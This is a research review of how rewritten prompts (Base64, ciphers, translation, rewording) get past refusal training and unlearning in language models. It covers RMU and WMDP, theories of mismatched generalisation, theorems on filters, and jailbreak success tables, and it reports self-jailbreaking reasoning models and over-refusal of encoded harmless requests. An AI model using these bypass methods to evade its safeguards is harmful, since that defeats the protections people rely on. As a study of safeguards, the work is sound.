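# Can Rewritten or Encoded Prompts Defeat Refusal Training and Unlearning in Language Models?

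## Refusal training, unlearning and the ways a prompt can be rewritten

Refusal training and unlearning are two methods for keeping a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from giving out dangerous information. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Unlearning changes the model so that it no longer has the information or can no longer use it. Researchers have tested both methods by translating a question, putting it in a simple code, rewording it or making it multiple-choice. If the model answers the new version but not the original, it still had the knowledge, and the safeguard depended on the form of the question.

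### Pretraining and refusal training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), uses $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to an output $y$ after an input $x$. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers do not enter facts individually, but a model trained often enough on an author's biography will give a high probability to the right year after the words "was born in".

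Pretraining gives a model abilities that its developer wants and some that the developer doesn't want. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes what developers usually do next. They first fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset of good answers. Then people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Refusal training is the part of this process that makes the model likely to respond to a dangerous request with a reply such as "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this." None of these steps requires the model to lose what it learned in pretraining.

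A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its refusal training was meant to prevent. The knowledge is still in the weights after that training, so a jailbreak only has to change which reply the model gives.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test with 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics, counts a reply as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology. It counts every other reply as a refusal, including one that starts with "Sure" and then gives nothing of use. A model that declines to answer therefore gets the same mark as one that doesn't know the answer, so a refusal score cannot show whether the model has the knowledge.

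### The case for unlearning, and the ideal it aims at

Unlearning began as a privacy measure. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the research to the question of whether a company could honour such a request without retraining its whole model.

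The safety argument for unlearning came later. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers can bypass refusal training and argues that an unlearned model lacks the dangerous knowledge, so even a successful jailbreak yields nothing useful. The Center for AI Safety's plain-language announcement of the project, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, draws a sharper contrast between existing safeguards, which teach a model to withhold knowledge, and unlearning, which removes it altogether.

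Li and colleagues envisioned a company that keeps the weights on its own servers, lets customers send prompts or fine-tune the model through an interface, and applies unlearning last, just before it serves the model. If the company instead filtered dangerous papers out of the pretraining data, a customer might put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. Unlearning applied after fine-tuning would remove that knowledge too.

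The ideal result is a model that nobody could distinguish from one trained without the data in question. Ren and colleagues state this formally. Call the texts whose content unlearning targets the forget set. Let $p^*$ be the output distribution of a model retrained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Unlearning then looks for

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two distributions and $\mathcal{P}$ contains the distributions that a given method can reach. The formula makes two demands at once. The unlearned model should give away as little as possible about the forget set, and on everything else it should behave as a normally trained model would. Researchers use a retain set, a collection of texts or questions outside the forget set, to preserve and check the rest.

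Retraining the model would meet the standard by definition, but *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) puts the cost of one training run for a large model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Most methods therefore edit the existing weights with the aim of getting close to $p^*$.

Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard", the field's usual name for retraining, in quotation marks for two reasons. First, retraining can leave out particular documents, but a concept spread across thousands of documents has no clear boundary. Second, a model can generalise, so one that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still draw something very like him. By the same reasoning, a model with a good general knowledge of biology may work out some of what it never read.

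A made-up fact avoids both difficulties. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors from attributes such as birthplace, genre and year of birth, and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned a model on these biographies and then applied an unlearning method to delete 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. No other text mentions these people, so the ideal model is easy to build by fine-tuning only on the remaining authors. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) reproduces one of the entries, for Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956. Nobody can deduce that year from general knowledge, so a model that gives it has either stored it or made a lucky guess.

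### How RMU works

The method that Li and colleagues proposed is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It works on activations, the vectors (long lists of numbers) that each layer of a model computes for each token and hands on to the next layer. They fine-tune one copy of the model and keep the original frozen for comparison. Training lowers a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

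The forget term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \right\|_2^2\right].$$

Here $x_f$ is a passage of $L_f$ tokens from the forget set, and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation that the model being trained produces for token $t$ at one chosen layer $\ell$. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a unit vector in a random direction, fixed before training, and the number $c$ scales it. The term is the squared distance between the activation and $c\mathbf{u}$, averaged over the tokens of the passage. Lowering it moves the activations on dangerous text towards a point unrelated to the text's meaning.

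The retain term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \right\|_2^2\right].$$

It measures how far the activations on a retain-set passage $x_r$ have drifted from those of the frozen original, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The chosen values were $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$ for Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 350$ for the larger Yi-34B.

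An earlier version of RMU, called CUT, steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's. Li and colleagues then found that the direction did not matter. The method worked because it made activations in an early layer very large, which made them hard for later layers to process. RMU therefore keeps the activations large but uses a random direction.

Training changes only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it, so all the later layers keep their original weights. The training data are running text. For biology, the forget set consists of papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, and for cybersecurity it consists of passages from the code-hosting site GitHub. The retain set is Wikitext, drawn from Wikipedia. The loss has no term for the same subject matter written in a cipher or posed as a quiz question, so only experiments can show whether the effect carries over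 to such inputs.

### WMDP, MMLU and the original results

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing any. Its four-choice questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The first release had 4,157 questions and came with the unlearning method CUT. The version published at the ICML conference in 2024 has 3,668 questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, and comes with RMU instead. The scores below are for the 2024 version.

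Random guessing on WMDP's four-option questions scores 25%. The scoring program takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The model therefore cannot refuse a question, so the score measures knowledge rather than willingness to answer. The 25% baseline only approximates the ideal one, which is the score of a model trained without the forget set. Such a model might score somewhat above 25% by ruling out implausible options.

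To check the proxy, Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. The model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the usual measure of what a model keeps. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes it as about 14,000 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, reports that people without special training scored 34.5% and estimates that experts would score 89.8%.

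RMU's results on three open models were as follows, with each cell giving accuracy before and after unlearning.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU outperformed the three older methods in the comparison. On Zephyr-7B, the best of those methods lowered the biology score only to 43.8% and reduced the MMLU score by seven points. RMU was also selective. Li and colleagues did not apply it to chemistry, and Zephyr-7B's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%.

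Unlearning damages knowledge close to its target. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance, and its accuracy on computer security fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. Losses like these are hard to see in MMLU's average over 57 subjects. Diamant and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to generate 100 safe questions each in biology and cybersecurity, on topics close to those in WMDP. In their own run of RMU on Zephyr-7B, MMLU fell by about one point, while accuracy on the safe biology questions fell from 98% to 47%. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity questions, so the exact size of the biology drop is somewhat uncertain, but a few bad questions are unlikely to explain a fall of 51 points.

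Li and colleagues also made claims about robustness, and the evidence for them varies a lot in strength.

They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since a linear probe can detect only information that is linearly encoded in the activations.

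They then tried GCG, an automated attack that uses a model's internals to search for a string of characters that triggers compliance. On the original Yi-34B, it succeeded in fewer than 50 steps. On the unlearned model, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. They described this test as qualitative. It used one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt on one model, which is too little evidence for a general claim that jailbreaks fail.

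Fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set, however, restored the lost performance in an experiment with the first release of the questions and the method. Li and colleagues reported this but placed it outside their threat model, because a company that controls its weights can always unlearn again before serving the model. They also wrote that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

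### Ways to rewrite a question

An input transformation is any change to a prompt's form that keeps its meaning. The table shows one question, "In what year was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?", rewritten using each main class of transformation. The correct answer to every version is 1956.

| Class | What happens to the question |
|---|---|
| Standard encoding | Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, turns "born" into "Ym9ybg==" |
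| Cipher | Moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet turns "born" into "obea" |
| Character changes | "In what yaer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti bron?" |
| Translation | "Quelle est l'année de naissance de Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti ?" |
| Rewording | "Which year saw the birth of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti?" |
| Irrelevant added text | A paragraph about ocean tides, followed by the original question |
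| Worked examples | The birth years of three other writers, as questions with answers, then the original question |
| New question format | Four years to choose from, or an unfinished sentence: "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in the year" |

Encodings and ciphers follow a reversible rule, so a reader who knows the rule can recover the original exactly. With translation and rewording, someone has to judge whether the new wording means the same as the original.

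Published classifications of prompt rewrites differ according to their purpose. NIST sorts the changes by the level at which they act (encodings, characters, words or the whole prompt) and groups them under mismatched generalisation, the hypothesis that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered. Xie and colleagues rewrote each of their 440 requests in 20 ways, producing 8,800 further prompts, and sorted the rewrites into writing styles, persuasion techniques, encodings and languages. Persuasive prompts, which add reasons for complying, and prompts that ask the model to play a character are jailbreaks or attempted jailbreaks, but they are not input transformations in the strict sense because they change the content of a request as well as its form.

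Tests of unlearning more often use the kinds of rewriting in the later rows of the table. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) includes translation and short passages of related context, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) puts filler text before the question, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) has multiple-choice and sentence-completion prompts among its eight kinds of test. They do this because, as Maini and colleagues warned, an unlearning method might change a model's outputs only for questions close to the one it trained on. In the birth-year case, the model would then fail on the wording in the forget set but answer correctly when the question was reworded.

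*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares each request with four reformulations, written in advance and sent identically to every model. To paraphrase a request without changing its meaning, it translates the English into a distant language and back, and accepts only results whose similarity to the original falls within a set range. But three of the four reformulations rely on the same Chinese translation software, so they are not independent samples of the ways a person might ask.

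Text added to a prompt can leak the answer. If the answer is 1956 and a worked example happens to mention that year, a correct reply doesn't show that the model's weights still contain the fact. Diamant and colleagues dropped one automated attack from their tests because the prompts it wrote often contained clues to the answers.

### Suppression and removal

Knowledge is suppressed if it remains in the model's weights but does not appear in answers, and removed if it is no longer there to recover. Refusal training is designed to suppress knowledge. Whether unlearning suppresses or removes it is an open question that has to be settled separately for each method. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a middle level, at which the internal traces of the knowledge are weaker but not gone, and classifies most methods that work by reversing the training signal as suppression.

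A model that has lost a fact and a model that merely fails to produce it can look identical from the outside. If asked for Al-Kuwaiti's year of birth in the wording of the forget set, both will give a wrong year. Diamant and colleagues found a real case with Llama-3-8B, which scored 69.1% on WMDP biology before unlearning. RMU lowered the score to 25.0%, and simNPO, which trains a model to disfavour the answers in the forget set, lowered it to 26.1%. The researchers then applied a range of attacks and took the highest score from any of them. The RMU model reached 28.1% and the simNPO model 60.1%, so simNPO had left most of the knowledge in the model.

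The Llama-3-8B result is weak evidence that RMU removed the knowledge, because the RMU version also lost 20 points on MMLU, and a model with that much general damage will resist extraction whether or not the knowledge is gone. The Zephyr-7B run is better evidence because the model kept its general ability, and the attacks raised its biology score only from 31.7% to 36.4%.

If any prompt brings the knowledge back without supplying it, the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. Even a hundred failed prompts don't prove removal, because the next might succeed, or the knowledge might be out of reach of prompts but recoverable with a little fine-tuning. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* describes earlier work in which training on just a few unrelated examples almost completely undid unlearning. Ren and colleagues class RMU as a method that aims to suppress knowledge, because it redirects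 activations and the underlying knowledge may remain.

Whether suppression is enough depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that a legal duty to erase someone's data may call for removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may need only suppression. But suppression is enough for the filter only if it still works when the form of the question changes.

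## Theoretical reasons why safeguards may not carry over to rewritten prompts

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed an influential explanation of why a refusal can depend on a question's form, which is that refusal training can fail through mismatched generalisation or competing objectives. Other researchers have since tested both ideas on small models and proved theorems about jailbreaks and about filters, which are separate programs that screen a model's prompts or answers. Nearly all of these arguments assume that the model still has the knowledge, so they apply to unlearning only where it has suppressed knowledge instead of removing it.

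### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining text is so varied that a model learns to read many languages, file formats and codes, and after fine-tuning it also follows instructions written in them. Refusal training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples. The model will therefore understand some inputs that look nothing like the requests it learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues argued that it responds to such inputs as if it had no safety training.

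Suppose a developer uses only plain English questions to train a model not to reveal Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's year of birth. If the model learned Base64 from web text, it can also read the same question in Base64, but its refusal training did not teach it to refuse questions in that form.

Under this hypothesis, a transformation defeats refusal training only if the model can read the transformed prompt and the safety data contain nothing similar. Wei and colleagues could not check either condition directly because they had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, and they described their confirmation of the hypothesis as indirect. Prompts they designed using the hypothesis often worked, but there could be other explanations for that.

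There is now some evidence on each condition. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models to decode text in nine ciphers and codes, and scored them from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at least 0.96 on three well-known methods but only 0.07 on Bacon's cipher, which is also simple but much rarer. They concluded that models decode only the methods that occur in their pretraining data. That seems plausible, though they inferred which ciphers were common rather than counting how often each occurred. Bacon's cipher also turns a text into nearly eight times as many tokens, which could be enough to explain the low score.

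*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models that share a training run but differ in the safety examples used for fine-tuning. On 1,212 human-written jailbreaks from the HarmBench test, the versions had similar weak points: a prompt's success against one version had a correlation of 0.82 with its success against the other. On 2,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, the correlation was only 0.39. The safety examples that differed included training material from WildJailbreak, so the weak points changed most on the kind of prompt whose examples had changed, as the hypothesis predicts. But the experiment used only three base models and one alternative set of safety data, and it tested jailbreaks in general, not encoded questions.

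### Competing objectives

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. A user can write a prompt so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction, or producing text that would be very unlikely in the pretraining data. The model may then comply even though its refusal training included many similar requests. Wei and colleagues called this failure "competing objectives".

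Control experiments supported this explanation. When the researchers kept a prompt's structure but changed its wording so that the instruction no longer conflicted with refusing, the prompt almost stopped working. These controls are better evidence than the success of the original prompts because they isolate the effect of the conflict.

More varied safety data should help against mismatched generalisation, but it would not resolve competing objectives, which Wei and colleagues traced to the quantity that training optimises. In a common form of preference training, that quantity includes a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, so training trades safety against staying close to that version. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, also blamed this penalty. They changed it for harmful prompts only, to keep the model close to the responses it would give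 to a safer version of the prompt. The average success rate of eleven kinds of attack on HarmBench fell from 42.0% to 37.0%. The small drop suggests that either the penalty is a minor cause or the change was a weak remedy.

Input transformations mainly test mismatched generalisation, while role-play and persuasion rely more on competing objectives. A single prompt can involve both.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, reproduced both failures in a small model trained on an artificial language. Each input named an operation and the symbols to apply it to, and certain pairings counted as unsafe. To imitate mismatched generalisation, they gave some operations a second name that never appeared in the safety data. They compared three kinds of safety training. One, which they called unlearning, trained the model towards a fixed refusal symbol and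 away from the unsafe answer.

All three methods made a small change to the weights that acted mainly on unsafe inputs and moved their activations away from those of safe inputs. The change had little effect on successful jailbreaks, which the model processed much as it did safe inputs. The separation of safe from unsafe inputs also appeared in Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models. The analysis covered only successful attacks, so it can't be used to estimate how often other attacks would succeed.

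### Scale and safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve the problem and might make it worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not interpret requests in Base64, so encoding a request did little to help an attacker. GPT-4 could follow these requests, but its safeguards were weaker for them than for plain text. As models can process more kinds of input, developers have to extend safeguards to each new kind and to the many possible combinations.

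The comparison is suggestive, but it involves only two models, which differed in safety training as well as size. Some role-play prompts also worked much less well on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a newer model can be safer against one class of prompt and more vulnerable to another. The argument shows only that refusal training won't necessarily keep pace with ability as models scale.

Wei and colleagues concluded from this that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognise a dangerous request written in it, and human reviewers have the same difficulty with text they cannot read. They argued that parity may be necessary but did not claim that it would be enough.

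There is evidence that a model can answer a harmful request even when it is capable of recognising it as unsafe. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examines reasoning models (models that write out their reasoning before answering) that were further trained on harmless problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. These models complied with harmful requests after persuading themselves that the requests were innocent, for example because the user was writing fiction. Yet when the researchers asked them to classify such requests, the models labelled 95–99% of them unsafe.

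### Refusing too much as well as too little

Some models refuse almost every request written in an unfamiliar form, although the simplest version of mismatched generalisation predicts that they will answer dangerous requests they can read in that form. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones with matching themes. They then replaced letters with look-alike characters and put the text in a template that announced the encoding.

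| Model | Harmful requests refused, plain → encoded | Harmless requests refused, plain → encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% → 99% | 10% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% → 91% | 11% → 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% → 93% | 16% → 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% → 91% | 1% → 63% |

On encoded text, Llama had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, while Qwen still largely distinguished them. A test with only harmful requests would have missed this difference and rated all four models as safe. In two of the four models, the template alone caused the loss of this distinction, even when the text inside it was plain. With a different encoding, Mistral refused everything because it could not read the text at all, a case the hypothesis does not cover.

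Zhang and colleagues also followed one model family through a complete published training process. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points on plain text and from 20 to 46 points on encoded text. Safety training on ordinary requests therefore carried over to encoded ones, but the difference between the two gaps stayed at about 35 points. Mismatched generalisation seems to be a matter of degree, and it can lead a model to distinguish poorly between harmful and harmless requests as well as to give unsafe answers.

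The results of Maskey and colleagues also suggest that some caution survives encoding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 99% of harmless texts written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, but only 64% of harmful instructions. Partial-match scores fell by the same amount, as they would if the model had refused outright. With another cipher, the exact-match score fell almost as far but the partial-match score fell much less, which looks more like small decoding errors. The overall drop therefore doesn't measure refusal alone.

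*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes the problem as a failure of invariance, in which changing the surface form of a harmful prompt changes the response even though the intent is the same. If $T(x)$ is a rewritten version of request $x$, the model should treat $T(x)$ as it treats $x$. This requirement usefully combines the two kinds of error, provided it also covers harmless requests. Otherwise a model could meet it by refusing every encoded prompt.

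### Fine-tuning as a change in the inferred task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) offered a more general account of how fine-tuning affects a model. A pretrained model can perform many tasks, and it has to infer from the prompt which one is wanted. On their account, fine-tuning mostly changes that inference and leaves the ability to do the other tasks in place. One way to write the idea is

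$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, t),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $t$ a possible task, such as answering the question or declining it. Refusal training makes "decline" the likelier task for dangerous questions in familiar forms. It need not change $P(y \mid x, t)$ for the task of answering. If an unusual form of the question takes the prompt outside the range where training shifted the inference, the model may go back to its earlier behaviour and answer.

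This resembles mismatched generalisation, but it applies to all fine-tuning, not only safety training. It also implies that the earlier behaviour should return intact, because the model never lost it.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found independent support in models whose abilities they knew exactly. In one experiment, they built a model that counted occurrences of one letter in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts differed by a fixed amount, so the model could get the right answers by counting the old letter and adding a constant.

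They called such an addition a wrapper. From the outside, the model seemed to have replaced one ability with another, but removing a few weights or neurons could bring the old one back. A little further training on the original kind of data also restored it. They found similar effects in a language model trained on simple children's stories.

The wrapper account extends to unlearning, since most unlearning methods are also a form of fine-tuning. A model could learn to act ignorant only when a question looks like the forget set, so its apparent ignorance would depend on the question's form. But Jain, Kirk and colleagues used small models and low learning rates, and they found only that fine-tuning rarely changes the underlying abilities. They also listed deletion of an ability as one possible effect of fine-tuning. A method designed to destroy knowledge may remove more than ordinary fine-tuning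 does.

### Theorems about jailbreaks

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain conditions, weakening a behaviour without removing it leaves prompts that bring it back. They treated the model's output distribution as a mixture:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\, \mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{P}_+$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_-$ is a badly behaved component, $\mathbb{P}_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. By Bayes' rule, a prompt $s$ changes that weight to

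$$\alpha(s) = \frac{\alpha\, \mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\alpha\, \mathbb{P}_-(s) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{P}_+(s)}.$$

A prompt that is more probable under $\mathbb{P}_-$ than under $\mathbb{P}_+$ raises the weight of $\mathbb{P}_-$. The proof assumes that the two components differ enough for each sentence to add, on average, more than $\beta$ to the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities. If $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence adds 1 to the logarithm, the two components have roughly equal weight after about 14 sentences. If $\alpha$ is exactly zero, $\alpha(s)$ is also zero for every prompt for which the formula is defined.

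The result has little bearing on a short question in Base64 because it concerns prompts long enough for their content to shift the mixture. Real models may also not divide neatly into good and bad components, although Wolf and colleagues found some evidence of this division in Llama models.

The framework of Su and colleagues is closer to input transformations. They divided each prompt into a concept, such as Al-Kuwaiti's year of birth, and a query, meaning the way of asking about it, and allowed an attacker to change only the query. The attacker then finds a working prompt with probability at least

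$$1 - \gamma_s\,(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\epsilon$ is how far a change of query can move the model's output distribution. The value of $a_\epsilon$ increases with $\epsilon$ and with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The value of $\gamma_s$ is larger when training has concentrated the model's outputs in a region that is safe even after such a move.

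This bound takes $\epsilon$ as given, so it doesn't predict how far translation or a cipher would move a model's output. If $\gamma_s$ is large enough, the bound falls below zero and carries no information, so it is weakest for the best-trained models. The proof also assumes that safety training leaves the harmful answers from pretraining among the model's possible outputs.

### Limits on external filters

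A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied filters that judge the meaning of a text. They first noted that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. Filtering programs by their behaviour is therefore undecidable in principle, although they conceded that this result does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

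Their main theorem does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user specifies, that the user may know how to undo it while the filter does not, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden after transformation. Under these assumptions, a filter that sees only the output must permit every text or none, because any innocent-looking text could be a transformed version of a forbidden one.

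The conclusion is less drastic in practice. For almost any harmless sentence, some rule would turn it into a forbidden one, but a user might already need to know the forbidden text to write that rule. The theorem does not distinguish this case from one where the user learns something new. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker usually has to choose a rule without seeing the output. The theorem also does not cover filters that check both the prompt and the output, and their analysis left out methods that read the model's internal activations.

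They also warned that a user might divide a task into parts, get permitted answers in different conversations, and combine them into something the filter would have blocked. Because nothing is disguised, even a perfect decoder would not help the filter. The user does, however, have to know how the parts fit together.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. They assumed a fast filter because a developer might as well use a slower one in place of the model. The proof also assumes that innocent prompts are highly varied and that time-lock puzzles (cryptographic problems that are quick to set but take a fixed, long computation to solve) exist.

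This result is a mathematical counterpart to safety-capability parity, with computing time in place of reading ability. It also reveals a problem with the principle, because a filter as powerful as the model would need safeguards of its own. But the theorem shows only that some such models exist, and Ball and colleagues conceded that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. Their broader conclusion that external filters cannot make AI safe goes further than the proof. They also proved a related result for output filters, including ones that run longer than the model, but it depends on a specially chosen standard of harm.

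The result does not apply to encodings that are quick to decode, such as Base64. The proof needs a hidden message that takes a long time to uncover, whereas a filter can decode Base64 almost instantly. If a filter misses a dangerous request in Base64, it does so because nobody built it to decode the text.

### Worst cases, success rates and unlearning

The theorems show that some prompt can defeat a safeguard, or that no filter can catch every prompt. An experiment on a cheap transformation $T$ measures how often it works on a chosen set of $N$ requests:

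$$\text{success rate}(T) = \frac{\text{number of requests } x_i \text{ for which the model answers } T(x_i)}{N}$$

Researchers have to measure this rate because it depends on which forms the model can read, what its safety data covered and which requests they chose. The rate could be zero for every encoding and translation they try, and the theorems would still be true because of a prompt nobody has found. It could also be high against a safeguard that none of the theorems covers.

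The arguments differ in the safeguards they concern and in what they require of the model.

| Argument | Safeguard | What the model must still have |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation (Wei and colleagues) | Refusal training, and unlearning by analogy | The knowledge, and the ability to read the new form |
| Competing objectives (Wei and colleagues) | Refusal training | The knowledge |
| Task inference (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan) | Fine-tuning in general, including unlearning | The earlier ability |
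| Mixture theorem (Wolf and colleagues) | Training that weakens a behaviour | A bad component with weight above zero |
| Bound on jailbreaks (Su and colleagues) | Preference training | Harmful answers among its possible outputs |
| Reversible transformations (Glukhov and colleagues) | Output filters | The ability to produce and transform forbidden text |
| Cost of filtering (Ball and colleagues) | Prompt filters | A harmful response to at least one prompt |

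None of these reasons applies to knowledge that is absent from the model. If nothing in its weights links Al-Kuwaiti to 1956, asking the question in Base64 or French cannot create the link.

*UnUnlearning* (2024) points out that even after knowledge is completely removed from a model, a user can put it back in the prompt, and the model can then behave as if it had never lost it. The paper concludes that developers would need to filter content even if unlearning were exact. A user who restores knowledge this way must already have it from another source, so removal still denies it to anyone whose only source is the model.

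## Experiments on refusal training with encoded, translated and reworded requests

Published success rates for rewritten requests range from 0% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in how many attempts researchers allowed and what else they put in the prompt, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the experiment was designed.

### Base64 and other encodings in 2023

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in late April and early May 2023. They used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's tests. The developers had used similar examples in their safety work, so the models should have been well prepared to refuse them. The researchers applied about 30 methods to each request and labelled every reply by hand as refused, answered (harmful and on topic) or unclear, which included replies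 where the model misread the request.

The first figure in each table cell is the share of requests the model answered, and the second is the share that got unclear replies. The model refused the rest.

| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3%, 3% | 0%, 0% | 3%, 0% |
| Base64, with a changed reply format | 34%, 0% | 38%, 6% | 3%, 91% |
| Base64, request only | 9%, 3% | 0%, 3% | 0%, 47% |
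| ROT13 (each letter moved 13 places) | 16%, 62% | 3%, 91% | 6%, 75% |
| Leetspeak (look-alike digits and symbols) | 9%, 6% | 0%, 0% | 6%, 3% |
| Vowels removed | 16%, 3% | 6%, 3% | 9%, 34% |

The large rises, from 3% to 34% on GPT-4 and from 0% to 38% on Claude, came from prompts that both encoded the request and told the model to change the format of its reply. When the researchers encoded only the request, GPT-4 answered three of the 32 requests, or five if the prompt contained nothing but the encoded text, compared with one when the requests were in plain text. With so few requests, differences of this size could be chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request mattered more than changing the reply, but their data only weakly support this, since GPT-4 answered two requests and Claude answered one when the prompt changed only the reply format.

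Even the 34% is imprecise. It stands for 11 requests out of 32, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$0.34 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{32}},$$

or about 18% to 50%. The whole interval is far above 3%, so the rise is very unlikely to be luck. But the experiment cannot distinguish a method that works on a fifth of requests from one that works on half of them. The interval also treats the requests as a random sample, whereas the researchers picked them to cover a list of harm categories.

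A low success rate can come from good safeguards or from poor reading:

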